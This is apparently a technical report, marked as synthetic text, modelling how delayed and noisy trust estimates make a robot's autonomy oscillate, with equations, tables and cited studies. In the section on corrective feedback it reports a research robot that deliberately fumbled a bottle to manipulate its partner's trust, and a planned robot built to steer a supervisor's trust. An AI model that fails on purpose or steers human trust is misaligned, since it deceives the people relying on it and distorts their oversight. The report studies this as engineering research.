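# Delay and noise in real-time trust estimates, and how they make a robot's autonomy oscillate

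## How a robot's autonomy comes to depend on an estimate of trust

Many robots share their work with a human operator. A survey drone or an inspection vehicle, for example, may steer itself for part of a job and follow a joystick for the rest. A robot's level of autonomy is how much it does without outside control. Often the operator chooses that level, or the designer fixes it in advance. Some robots, most of them still in laboratories and simulators, adjust it themselves based on an estimate of how much the operator trusts them. The reasoning is that operators tend to interrupt or switch off a robot that does more than they are comfortable with, while a robot that does less than they would allow wastes their time.

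*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers that each tested a mathematical model of trust in a robotics experiment. Most of the experiments ran in simulation. According to the review, robots seldom use such models to change their behavior during an interaction, although more researchers have begun to build robots that do.

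Nobody can observe trust directly, so the robot relies on measurements that arrive late and are partly wrong. Its response then changes what the operator sees next. Under some conditions, this makes the robot's autonomy swing up and down even when nothing about the task has changed.

### Trust, the estimate and the rule

The standard definition of trust, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Vinanzi and colleagues describe it as a willingness to delegate responsibility for a task and accept the risk. Their description is closer to what a robot must estimate to set how much it does alone, so in this report trust means the operator's willingness to leave a task to the robot, expressed as a level between 0 and 1 that changes with experience.

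Lee and See distinguish attitudes from intentions and behaviour, because workload and self-confidence also shape what people intend and do. An operator may trust the robot and still lack the time to engage it. The distinction matters most when a robot infers trust from behaviour.

Representing trust as a single number is also a simplification. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on driving ground robots remotely over rough terrain, points out that an operator may trust a robot's terrain map but distrust its path planning. It also argues for treating trust as a hidden state that keeps changing, rather than as a survey score.

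The trust estimate is the robot's current figure for the operator's hidden level of trust, computed from measurements. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) gives a fairly complete example. Its program predicts trust in each robot from the previous trust value, the robot's performance, the operator's performance and recent faults. It then corrects the prediction using the operator's interventions and occasional direct reports.

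Trust-gated autonomy is a rule that uses the trust estimate to set how much a robot does on its own. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, describe a simple version for a simulated search-and-rescue team. They define autonomy as one minus the probability that a robot obeys an instruction that conflicts with its own reasoning, so a robot at 0.9 obeys one such instruction in ten. In calm periods, autonomy rises and falls in proportion to estimated trust. When trust is low or has just broken down, the robots also explain themselves and try to repair it, because adjusting autonomy alone would leave a distrusted robot idle or micromanaged by its operator.

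Other rules switch between modes at a threshold, and higher trust can reduce the robot's autonomy. In Wang and colleagues' system, a more trusted robot receives more destinations, but high trust also prompts a switch from autonomous to manual route planning. The idea is that an operator who trusts a robot will guide it through narrow gaps that the cautious automatic planner avoids.

### Once round the loop

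For example, a robot might inspect pipework in a factory while one operator watches from a control room. The share of the route that the robot drives alone equals the trust estimate. At an estimate of 0.6, it drives 60% of the route and the operator drives the rest. The robot takes the easy stretches first, so as its share grows, it has to handle tighter corners and wetter floors, where it hesitates and scrapes things.

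Suppose trust and the estimate are both steady at 0.6, and then the estimate rises to 0.7. Under the rule, the robot takes over another tenth of the route. The new stretches are harder, and the operator sees more scrapes. The robot's performance used to warrant a trust level of 0.6 but now warrants only 0.3, so the operator's trust starts to fall towards 0.3. Later measurements detect the fall, the estimate drops, and the robot hands the harder stretches back to the operator. It performs well again on the easy stretches that remain, and trust recovers.

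The allocation loop is the cycle in which the trust estimate sets the robot's autonomy, autonomy shapes the operator's experience, and that experience changes the operator's trust. In the inspection robot, a rise in the estimate leads to events that lower trust, so the feedback is corrective.

Two numbers describe how strongly and how quickly trust responds. The loop gain, K, is the shift in the level trust is heading towards for each unit of change in the estimate. Here a rise of 0.1 in the estimate moves that level by 0.3, so K is 3. The trust time constant, τ, is the time trust takes to move about 63% of the way to a new level after a change in experience, and here it is 60 seconds. Both values are illustrative, not measured.

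The gain K is the product of two factors. The first is the steepness of the allocation rule, which is 1 because a rise of 0.1 in the estimate adds 0.1 to the robot's share. The second is how much worse the robot looks for each addition to its share, which is 3. A designer can halve K by halving the steepness of the rule, without changing how the robot drives.

Studies of people support each link in the circle separately. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a model to people's choices in a delivery task and found that they were more likely to let the robot work autonomously when their trust was high. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) supports the link from autonomy back to trust. Its participants steered a robot remotely along a set path and trusted it more when it had more control, even though they had less.

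That last result is the opposite of what happens with the inspection robot, where more autonomy ends up lowering trust. The likely explanation is that participants followed the path more accurately with the robot's help and reported lower trust when they struggled. In the factory, extra autonomy instead exposes the robot's weaknesses. If a robot like the one in the tracking study raised its own autonomy whenever its estimate of trust rose, trust would rise further, which is reinforcing feedback. The sign of the feedback therefore depends on the task as well as on the rule for setting autonomy.

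There is much less evidence on the complete loop. The delivery study left real-time trust estimation to a later experiment. Li and Zhang tested the loop with 16 participants, and their adaptive robots succeeded more often than robots with fixed autonomy. But the adaptive robots also used trust repair. The study measured success, duration, number of commands and questionnaire responses, which cannot show whether autonomy settled or oscillated during a trial.

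### The first-order model of trust

In words, trust moves towards the level that the robot's current performance deserves, quickly when the gap is wide and slowly when it is narrow. With T for trust and D for the deserved level, the rate of change is

dT/dt = (D − T) / τ

When τ is 60 seconds, a gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.11 after one minute and 0.04 after two. Engineers call such a model first-order because the past affects future trust only through the present level of trust.

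The model descends from a time-series equation that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write the equation out as

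T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance and F marks a fault. A₁ and A₂ weight performance and faults, the φ terms carry over what happened on the previous trial, and a(t) is random disturbance. The φ₁T(t−1) term is important because it makes trust depend partly on its value one trial earlier, so one bad trial lowers trust without wiping it out.

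Gao and Lee later used a shorter form, which the same review gives as

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + ε(n)

At each step, trust moves a fixed fraction s of the way towards B, the operator's belief about what the automation can do, and ε is again random. Lee and Moray's equation reduces to this form if we drop the fault terms and the previous trial's performance and make the two remaining weights add up to one. Replacing B with the deserved level D, leaving out the random term and making the steps very short gives the equation for dT/dt above. For the inspection robot, a 10-second step corresponds to an s of about 0.15.

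In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) fitted models to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated search by a group of robots. Adding a second step of memory to the basic model made little difference to the predictions for any participant. Using a single τ for both gains and losses of trust is a simplification, because about a third of the participants fell into a group that lost trust faster than they gained it, and about 8% into a group that did the opposite.

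A τ of 60 seconds also describes only part of what people mean by trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish reactions to the present situation, which occur over seconds or minutes, from trust learned over hours or days and dispositions formed over years. The inspection robot's model describes only those reactions, and even their fitted speeds differ from person to person. Lee and Moray counted time in trials, so their equation gives no value for τ in seconds.

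Two more lines close the loop. With E for the trust estimate, d for the delay and n for measurement noise, all for the inspection robot near its resting level of 0.6:

E(t) = T(t − d) + n(t)

D(t) = 0.6 − 3 × (E(t) − 0.6), with limits at 0 and 1

The robot's estimate of trust is the level of trust d seconds ago plus an error. When the estimate changes, the deserved level changes three times as much in the opposite direction.

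### Where delay and noise enter

Delay is the time between a change in trust and when the allocation rule acts on it. Each stage adds to the delay, and the computer is not necessarily the slowest stage. The seconds in this table are again illustrative.

| Stage | What takes the time | Inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | The operator's body or behaviour starts to show the change | 3 s |
| Waiting | The next measurement is not yet due; with one every 20 s, the latest reading is on average 10 s old | 10 s |
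| Averaging | The robot uses the mean of its last two readings, one of them 20 s older than the other | 10 s |
| Computing | The program turns readings into an estimate | 1 s |
| Changing mode | The robot warns the operator and hands over or takes over | 6 s |

The total averages 30 seconds and varies between 20 and 40, depending on how recently the last measurement came in. Real systems contain the same stages. Williams and colleagues let participants report changes in trust whenever they liked, and paused the simulation if 45 seconds passed without a report. Li and Zhang's program gathers the commands that pass between operator and robots over a window of time and treats trust as constant within it, so a change early in the window doesn't affect the estimate until the window closes.

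Measurement noise is variation in a measurement that occurs without any change in trust. Some of it comes from the person's answer. Participants in Williams and colleagues' study could change their reported trust only in steps of five percentage points, and people also press the wrong button or use the same scale differently from one hour to the next. Noise also comes from the sensor, for instance when an eye tracker loses the pupil.

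The most troublesome noise has causes other than trust. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) warn in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* that workload, fatigue and situation awareness (how well the operator grasps what is going on) also influence gaze and button presses. Such errors can last. Averaging several readings may remove a spike from a loose sensor contact, but it does not reduce an error caused by fatigue, because a tired operator stays tired for the whole shift.

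### Changed trust, a wrong estimate and an old one

A falling trust estimate can mean quite different things, and in a log of the robot's decisions they may look alike.

An estimate of trust can change because trust itself has changed. Suppose the inspection robot scrapes a pipe in view of the camera and keeps driving badly, so that its performance warrants a trust level of only 0.3. If its share of the route stays fixed, trust falls from 0.6 to 0.48 after 30 seconds and to 0.41 after a minute. An estimate that falls with it is correct, and the robot should give back part of the route.

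An error in the estimate can change the operator's actual trust. Suppose trust is steady at 0.6 and the operator takes the controls to photograph a valve. The program counts the takeover as a sign of distrust and lowers the estimate to 0.5. The robot then hands a tenth of the route to the operator and keeps only easy stretches. It performs better as a result, so the level of trust it deserves rises to 0.9. If the estimate stays at 0.5 for 20 seconds after the handover, the operator's trust climbs to about 0.69.

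An estimate can also be accurate when it is measured but out of date when the robot uses it. In the scraped-pipe example, suppose the robot has a perfect sensor but a delay of 30 seconds. One minute after the scrape, it acts on a figure of 0.48, which was the operator's trust half a minute earlier. Trust has since fallen to 0.41, so the robot keeps control of more of the route than the operator now wants it to have. Once trust begins to recover, the same delay makes the figure too low. A researcher who later compared each reading with the operator's trust at the moment of measurement would find no error.

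Averaging over more readings would soften the false alarm at the valve. It would also make the figure after the scrape older still.

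## When a late estimate makes autonomy swing, and when it does not

A late estimate does not always make autonomy swing. Suppose a false alarm costs the inspection robot a tenth of its route for a few seconds. That small disturbance grows into a repeating swing only if four conditions hold together:

- The feedback is corrective, so a rise in the estimate leads to events that lower trust.
- The loop gain K is above 1.
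- The delay is long compared with the trust time constant τ.
- The allocation rule treats the old estimate as if it were current.

The conditions apply to robots whose share of the work varies smoothly with the trust estimate. If a robot switches between modes at a threshold, its autonomy can swing for other reasons too.

### Does more autonomy lower trust or raise it?

The inspection robot's feedback is corrective because each addition to its share is harder than the work it already does. Williams, Chapman and Manzie (2024), in *An Event-Triggered Framework for Trust-Mediated Human-Autonomy Interaction*, simulated a milder case. A commander directs ten robots that search in a ring formation for ten survivors. As the commander's trust grows, the ring widens. In a wider ring, the robots cover more ground but are more scattered and detect survivors less reliably, which lowers their performance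 score and then the commander's trust.

The correction in that simulation is weak. The share of survivors found makes up 90% of the score, and how closely the robots keep together makes up the rest. Once the robots have found everyone, the width of the ring affects only the smaller part, and the published equations then give a loop gain of a few hundredths. With frequent updates, simulated trust settled at the same level whether it started at 0.01, 0.50 or 0.99. The commander's trust sets the width directly, so the simulation contains no trust estimate.

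Feedback can also be corrective because the robot deliberately steers trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm clears three water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. Its human partner can step in and take any object, and the robot uses those interventions to infer trust and choose its next object. With a wary partner, it starts with the bottles, because dropping one does no harm. When the robot was likely to drop the glass, it sometimes fumbled a bottle on purpose so that an overly trusting partner would step in before it reached for the glass.

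A high estimate thus led to a failure that lowered trust, and a low estimate led to easy successes that raised it. Chen and colleagues' robot was maximising the team's score, and trust was a means to that. Williams and colleagues plan a robot that works more like a thermostat, using its estimate to guide the supervisor's trust towards a suitable level. Such a robot could have corrective feedback even if it were good at every part of its job. Its designer would also choose how strongly the robot steers trust, and could therefore make K as large as they liked.

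A serious objection to the oscillation argument is that many robots do well with more autonomy, and people trust a robot more when it does well. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises several decades of experiments in which trust rose after automation succeeded and fell, by more, after it failed. If extra autonomy brings more successes, it raises trust, which raises autonomy further. The feedback is then reinforcing, and the argument no longer holds because it assumes feedback that opposes change.

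(The vocabulary is a trap here. The same paper credits Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch with a "positive loop" that successes trigger and a "negative loop" that failures trigger. Those names refer to the direction in which trust moves. Whether feedback is corrective depends on what the robot does afterwards, and whether that brings trust back.)

For some robots, it is hard to tell in advance whether the feedback will be reinforcing or corrective. A University of Southampton project plans to adjust a drone swarm's autonomy using brain signals that appear when an operator notices an error. Higher trust would give the swarm more autonomy, and lower trust would let operators fly the drones by hand. The feedback is reinforcing if the swarm finds casualties better than a busy operator does, but corrective if the extra autonomy leads the swarm into situations it handles badly.

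Reinforcing feedback mainly produces drift. Suppose the inspection robot impressed its operator more with every stretch it took over, so that a rise of 0.1 in the estimate raised the deserved level of trust by 0.15, a reinforcing gain of 1.5. If trust starts slightly above its resting level, the gap doubles about every 83 seconds with no delay. A delay of 30 seconds slows the drift, so the gap doubles about every 141 seconds. Trust and autonomy move together towards an extreme where the robot drives nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on the direction of the first small error.

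Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, analyses an equation of the same form as the inspection robot's. Disturbances die out if the reinforcing gain is below 1 and do not if it is 1 or more, regardless of the delay.

Once a robot's autonomy has dropped to its low extreme, it may be especially hard to raise again. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) distinguishes automation whose capability people can observe while it is idle from automation whose capability they can observe only by using it. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they ignore its advice, but people can't tell whether a photocopier sorts pages properly without using the sorter. In Gao and Lee's model, when the operator can no longer see how capable the automation is, belief in it drifts back to its initial level.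 If the operator was sceptical from the start, a robot that lost its autonomy early would have little chance to regain it.

So the objection holds for robots that are working within their competence. It is weaker for a robot whose autonomy can keep growing, because most robots do some work badly. While the additional work is easy, reinforcing feedback increases the robot's share of the work. Once the additional work is too hard, more autonomy starts to reduce trust, and the feedback becomes corrective. Drift could therefore bring a robot into the range where its autonomy can oscillate, though this is an inference from the model and experimenters have not observed it.

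### Why an old estimate pushes the wrong way

Suppose the inspection robot's trust estimate is 40 seconds late, and its operator's trust has just climbed back to 0.6 after a dip. The robot should now return to its usual share of the route. But for the next 40 seconds it acts on earlier readings, all below 0.6. So it keeps to the easy stretches, drives better than a trust level of 0.6 warrants, and raises trust above 0.6.

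By the time the first reading above 0.6 takes effect, the operator's trust has already peaked. The robot starts to take on harder stretches and keeps adding them for about another half minute, because the readings it receives are still rising. Meanwhile, the operator's trust has fallen back below 0.6. The robot's autonomy is therefore highest when trust is already too low, so trust keeps falling and the same sequence begins in the other direction.

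During such a swing, trust would return to 0.6 on its own if the robot's share stayed fixed at 0.6, because the robot's driving at that share warrants that level of trust. A prompt correction by the robot speeds up this return, but a correction that arrives between a quarter and three quarters of a swing late opposes it on balance. The swing grows once the mistimed correction is stronger than the unaided return. When K is 1 or less, the swing cannot grow at any delay, because even a correction with the worst possible timing is no stronger than the unaided return.

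### The critical delay

The critical delay is the delay above which a disturbance grows instead of dying out. To find it, let x be the gap between trust and its resting level of 0.6. If we leave out noise and stay away from the limits at 0 and 1, the equations for the inspection robot combine into

τ dx/dt = −x(t) − K x(t − d)

The first term on the right is the unaided return and the second is the robot's late correction. At the critical delay the swing neither grows nor shrinks, so x follows a steady wave, x = A cos(ωt), where A is the height of the wave and ω sets how fast it repeats. Substituting the wave into the equation gives two requirements:

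K cos(ωd) = −1

K sin(ωd) = ωτ

Squaring both and adding them gives K² = 1 + (ωτ)², so ω = √(K² − 1)/τ. The first requirement gives ωd = π − arccos(1/K). Dividing this by ω gives the critical delay:

d = τ(π − arccos(1/K)) / √(K² − 1)

Each full swing at that point lasts 2πτ/√(K² − 1). If K is below 1, no angle satisfies the first requirement, because a cosine cannot go below −1. At K = 1 the period would be infinite, so there is no steady wave there either. Trust settles when there is no delay, and a growing delay could stop it from settling only by first producing a steady wave. Trust therefore settles at every delay when K is 1 or less. Nishiguchi proves the same result and formula by a different method.

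For a trust time constant of 60 seconds, the formula gives these values. The second column, which comes from the same equation, shows the delay above which trust overshoots its resting level, even if the overshoot dies out.

| Loop gain K | Overshoot begins | Critical delay | Length of one swing at the critical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 s | none | – |
| 1.5 | 12 s | 123 s | 337 s |
| 2 | 9 s | 73 s | 218 s |
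| 3 | 7 s | 41 s | 133 s |
| 5 | 4 s | 22 s | 77 s |

The table also shows that "long compared with the trust time constant" is a rough description of the delay that makes autonomy oscillate. A delay of little more than a third of τ is enough at K = 5, but at K = 1.5 it has to be twice τ.

With K at 3 and an average delay of 30 seconds, the inspection robot is stable, but not comfortably so. After a disturbance, each peak in trust is about 54% as high as the one before, so a single false alarm can leave visible swings in the robot's share for several minutes. At a delay of 40 seconds, each swing is only about 2% smaller than the last, and at 50 seconds it is about 44% larger. The swings eventually stop growing because the deserved level of trust cannot go below 0 or above 1. Once they reach those limits, they settle into an oscillation that neither grows nor dies out. These figures come from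 the model with illustrative inputs, and no experiment has measured such a swing in a person's trust.

The robot averages two readings of different ages, so its delay is a mixture rather than a single fixed value. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (Bernard, 2009) shows that if a corrective loop is stable with a single delay, it is also stable with any fixed mixture of delays that has the same mean. A designer who knows only the mean delay can therefore use the table as a cautious guide. The result does not cover a delay that changes over time, as happens when a robot waits 20 seconds between measurements.

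### Lowering the loop gain

A designer who cannot make the estimate arrive sooner can make the robot respond to it less strongly. Halving the steepness of the inspection robot's rule also halves K, which raises the critical delay from 41 to 123 seconds. With the delay still at 30 seconds, each peak in trust is then about 6% as high as the previous one, down from 54%. If the designer cuts the steepness to a third of its original value, K falls to 1 and no delay can make a swing grow.

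Lowering K also makes the robot adapt less. Suppose a leak wets the floor and lowers the level of trust the robot deserves by 0.2, whatever its share of the route. With K at 3, the robot gives up 5% of the route and trust settles 0.05 below its old level. With K at 1, it gives up about 3% and trust settles 0.1 below. At the lower setting, the robot therefore does somewhat more than the operator would like for as long as the floor stays wet.

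However, a gentler rule also reduces the effect of a wrong estimate. If the estimate is always 0.1 too high, trust settles 0.075 too low at K = 3 but only 0.05 too low at K = 1.

Changing which work the robot takes on first would also lower K. If the inspection robot drove the same mix of easy and hard stretches at every share, a larger share would not make its driving look worse, and K would be close to zero. But the robot would then scrape pipes even when trust was low, which is when its operator least wants to see that.

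The robot could also ignore small changes in trust. *Active trust management for successful human robot teaming* (2025) proposes a "trust satisficing" perspective, which accepts that trust fluctuates even in normal operation. A rule based on this idea could keep autonomy constant while the estimate stays within an acceptable band. The loop gain would be zero inside the band, but the rule would still have to avoid the problems of a threshold at the band's edges.

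In some systems the designer does not control how steeply autonomy rises with trust, because the operator decides how much to leave to the robot. *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of robots that can ask a human supervisor for assistance, compared people's ratings of their trust in the robot with their ratings of how much they relied on it. In a straight-line fit, reliance rose by 0.63 points for each point of trust. The answers scattered more at lower trust, and no participant gave any of the three lowest trust ratings. A loop gain based on such a line would therefore be least certain at low trust, where a designer would most want to know it.

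None of these figures is a loop gain for a real robot. Calculating one would require measuring how much a change in the trust estimate alters the robot's work, and how much the altered work changes the level the operator's trust moves towards.

### Rules that allow for the delay

The formula for the critical delay assumes that the robot treats each old estimate as current. The robot could instead work out how trust has probably changed since then. In the scraped-pipe example, a robot that had data on how badly it had been driving, and on how quickly its operator's trust responds, could have calculated from the old reading of 0.48 that trust had since fallen to 0.41.

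Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot does part of this by planning several moves ahead, using a model of how trust changes after successes, failures and interventions. The critical-delay formula therefore does not apply to it, even though the robot's feedback is corrective. Prediction introduces its own risks when the trust model is wrong, and the most important number in that model is how fast trust changes.

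### How fast human trust moves

The user study by Williams and colleagues gives some idea of how realistic the 60-second time constant is. Participants searched for 30 survivors in a simulated square 50 km wide, using a slider to set the radius of the robots' formation between 1 and 10 km. Wider formations moved faster but were worse at detecting survivors. Participants also did subtraction problems in a chat box and pressed a button to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The study measured only how trust responds to performance, because no program used those reports to adjust the robots' autonomy.

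In the simpler, first-order model, trust at each step is a fraction of the previous step's trust plus an effect of recent performance and a constant. Engineers call that fraction the pole. With a pole of 0.9, trust moves a tenth of the way back to its resting level at each step, and with a pole close to 1 it hardly moves. The second-order model has two poles. Across participants, the dominant one was between 0.9 and 1.00, and the other was below 0.10, so the extra memory almost vanished within a single step. This explains why the simpler model did nearly as well.

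Converting a pole into seconds requires the length of a step, which the paper does not state directly. Its program averages performance over windows of 5 to 120 steps, and its results give the lengths of the same windows in seconds, which implies that a step is one second. The time constant is then −1/ln(pole) seconds, or about 9.5 seconds for a pole of 0.9, 100 seconds for 0.99, and 1,000 seconds for 0.999.

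Williams and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their poles when the search was going badly and when it was going well. They judged how the search was going by comparing the recent rate of finds with the rate over the search so far. The table converts each group's poles into time constants. The last column gives the critical delay for a loop gain of 3, calculated conservatively from the shorter of the two time constants.

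| Group | Share of participants | Time constant, search going badly | Time constant, search going well | Critical delay at K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59% | 500 s | 333 s | 225 s |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 83 s | 333 s | 56 s |
| Optimistic | 8% | 250 s | 34 s | 23 s |

At a given K, the critical delay is proportional to the time constant, so more delay is tolerable when trust changes slowly. A 30-second delay in an inspection robot would be well within the limit for most of these people, but over it for the optimistic group. Individuals differ even more, and a participant with a pole of 0.9 would have a critical delay of about 6 seconds. A designer who wanted one safe delay for everyone would have to set it for the few people whose trust changes fastest, and would need some way of knowing how fast it changes.

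People also differ in ways that a time constant doesn't capture. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) found wide differences in initial trust in automation. Participants who reported good experiences with vehicle automation began with an average trust score of 88.6, compared with about 77 for participants overall. Trust typically dropped sharply when people first saw the automation make a mistake, and it usually recovered by less than it had initially risen. If a robot measures its operator's responses in the first few minutes, those figures could therefore be wrong after its first failure.

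The longer time constants in the table are rough. The University of Melbourne's *Would you trust a swarm of robots?*, a recruitment page with the same ethics approval number as the user study, describes searches of about three minutes. A search that short can show that trust changes slowly, but it can hardly distinguish a time constant of 333 seconds from one of 500. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since a pole printed as 0.998 could correspond to a time constant anywhere from about 400 to 670 seconds.

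Trust may also have looked slower to change than it was because people reported it coarsely and intermittently. If the reconstructed record stays flat between reports, the best prediction of trust at most steps is its previous value, which pulls the fitted pole towards 1.

In the model fitted to the pessimistic group, better performance lowers trust, which is odd enough to make that group's figures doubtful. If the model were right, the feedback would have the opposite sign for a third of the participants, and a robot that drove worse with more autonomy would gain their trust by driving worse. A poor fit to short records seems a more likely explanation.

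Slow trust is also safer only if it is slow both to respond to new evidence and to return to its resting level, as it is in the inspection robot's model when the time constant is long. Suppose an operator's trust drops as quickly as before after a scrape but takes twice as long to recover. In the model, this doubles τ to 120 seconds and K to 6, and the critical delay falls from 41 seconds to 35.

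If trust changes as slowly as it appears to in the largest group, oscillation would be hard to observe in a laboratory. With a time constant of 333 seconds and a loop gain of 3, one full swing at the critical delay takes about 12 minutes, so a three-minute search would end before trust had completed a quarter of a swing.

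## Noise and delay at a switching threshold

Many robots have only two or three modes and switch between them when an estimate crosses a threshold, so the formula for the critical delay does not apply to them directly. A rise in the estimate has no effect until it crosses the threshold, and then a large block of work shifts between the person and the robot at once.

Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, tested a threshold rule on a simulated ground vehicle with simulated operators. The trust estimate is a running score that rises when the vehicle completes a command and falls when the operator interrupts it. When the score reaches −5, the program tries a different speed or distance from obstacles. When it reaches 5, the program adopts the current settings permanently.

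People also switch at thresholds. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a model to 16 people who could turn a simulated car's automation on or off while driving past construction zones. In the model, each driver has a threshold for trust, perceived risk and workload, and uses the automation when trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. Trust, perceived risk or both explained most participants' switching, and workload mattered for only one person. The model assumes that turning the automation on or off doesn't affect how trust changes. This is reasonable for an experiment in which the automation never made a mistake, but it leaves out the effect that could make a driver switch back and forth.

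### Why any delay is enough

Suppose the inspection robot has two modes. In the low-autonomy mode, it drives only the easy stretches, and the operator's trust moves toward 0.8. In the high-autonomy mode, it drives nearly every stretch and often scrapes pipes, so trust moves toward 0.2. The robot uses the high-autonomy mode when the trust estimate is above 0.5 and the low-autonomy mode when it is below. The trust time constant is still 60 seconds, and for now the estimate is delayed but otherwise accurate.

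Trust cannot settle under the switching rule because each mode pushes it across the 0.5 threshold. It rises toward 0.8 in the low-autonomy mode and falls toward 0.2 in the high-autonomy mode. After each crossing, it keeps moving in the same direction until the robot reacts. With a smooth rule, the robot's correction shrinks as trust nears its resting level, so a disturbance can die out. The switching rule applies the full correction however close trust is to 0.5.

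The loop gain K leads to the same conclusion. A threshold is an infinitely steep allocation rule, because the smallest rise in the estimate across 0.5 changes the deserved level of trust by 0.6. The critical delay shrinks as K grows, so at a threshold it is zero. Erneux (2024), in *Strong delayed negative feedback*, analyzes this limit in a simpler loop with no unaided return. The critical delay there is π/(2κ), where κ is the steepness of the response, so making the response ten times as steep cuts the critical delay to a tenth.

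The argument holds only if the threshold lies between the levels that trust moves toward in the two modes. If the robot drove well enough in its high-autonomy mode to deserve a trust level of 0.6, trust would settle there and the robot would stay in that mode. If the feedback were reinforcing, with trust moving toward 0.8 in the high-autonomy mode and 0.2 in the low-autonomy mode, the robot would normally get stuck in one mode.

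Floyd and colleagues' vehicle avoids the problem in another way. Its program restarts the score whenever it changes the settings, so evidence about the old settings cannot count against the new ones. It also never goes back to a combination it has rejected. The vehicle therefore cannot cycle between two behaviours, but it will keep a setting it has adopted even if the operator's preferences change.

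### The size and period of the swing

When trust rises through 0.5, the robot remains in its low-autonomy mode for another d seconds. During that time, trust covers a fraction 1 − e^(−d/τ) of the remaining distance to 0.8. The peak is therefore above the threshold by

A = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−d/τ))

The robot then changes mode, and trust takes τ ln(1 + A/0.3) seconds to fall back to 0.5. The lower half of the swing mirrors the upper half, so one full swing lasts

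P = 2d + 2τ ln(1 + A/0.3)

With a delay of 20 seconds, A is 0.085 and trust takes 15 seconds to return to the threshold. Trust therefore swings between about 0.415 and 0.585, with a period of about 70 seconds. Erneux's exact formulas for the same kind of loop in a model of blood-cell production give the same figures when scaled to the robot.

| Delay | Range of trust | Period | Mode changes per hour |
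|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.476 to 0.524 | 19 s | 370 |
| 10 s | 0.454 to 0.546 | 37 s | 190 |
| 20 s | 0.415 to 0.585 | 70 s | 100 |
| 30 s | 0.382 to 0.618 | 100 s | 70 |
| 60 s | 0.310 to 0.690 | 179 s | 40 |

A faster sensor makes the swings in trust smaller but the mode changes more frequent. A model of Parkinson's tremor in *A Slow Axon Antidromic Blockade Hypothesis for Tremor Reduction* shows the same trade-off, although it has no threshold. In that model, a shorter delay in the loop that controls the hand makes the tremor smaller but faster.

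A shorter delay may leave the operator worse off. Of the inspection robot's original 30 seconds of delay, 10 come from the operator's reaction, the computing and the change of mode, and these would remain even if the sensor needed no waiting or averaging. The robot would then change mode about every 19 seconds and spend 6 of them on the handover. The operator's trust would look almost steady, within 0.05 of the threshold, but the job would be close to unworkable. A rule based only on the trust estimate does not include the burden of these handovers. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes a penalty for each one. In its analysis, when a switch demands more mental effort, the human must be more inclined to intervene before taking over is worthwhile.

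When the delay is short compared with τ, the period is close to four times the delay and hardly depends on how fast trust changes. For people in the user study by Williams and colleagues whose trust changed slowly, with a time constant of 333 seconds, a threshold rule with a 30-second delay would complete a cycle in under two minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for the smooth rule at its critical delay. But trust would move only 0.026 either side of the threshold, or about 0.05 in total, which is one step on the participants' scale. A researcher would see the mode changes in the robot's log but could easily miss the change in trust.

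### Threshold loops that people have built

All of these figures come from the model. In 2024, Williams and colleagues described the analysis of complete loops of trust and autonomy as an open challenge. The best physical evidence comes from loops that sense something other than trust.

Longtin and Milton (1988), in *Complex Oscillations in the Human Pupil Light Reflex*, built a very similar loop with human eyes. A pupil normally regulates light by shrinking when the light is bright. They disabled this regulation by shining a beam narrow enough to pass through the pupil at any size, and replaced it with an electronic switch that turned the light on when the pupil's area rose above a threshold and off when it fell below. The pupil took about 0.3 seconds to start reacting, and the electronics added 0.1 seconds.

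The pupil opened and closed repeatedly when the threshold lay between the area it approached with the light on and the area it approached with the light off. Longtin and Milton could vary the average period from 1 to 8 seconds by changing the threshold and the delay. The equation predicted the period to within 20%, and usually to within 10%. It is the same equation as the inspection robot's, except that pupils shrink faster than they widen.

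This supports the mathematics better than its application to trust. A pupil reacts automatically, whereas an operator may notice that the robot keeps switching modes and trust it less as a result. If that lowered the level that trust approaches in the low-autonomy mode to below 0.5, the oscillation would stop and the robot would stay in that mode.

Delay also moves the point at which a system switches. In *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018), a controller drove a pair of loosely meshing gears back and forth. It was programmed to switch at ±0.1 radians per second, but the delay made it switch at ±0.2. Likewise, the inspection robot's log would record every mode change at a trust estimate of 0.5, although the operator's actual trust at those moments was 0.585 or 0.415.

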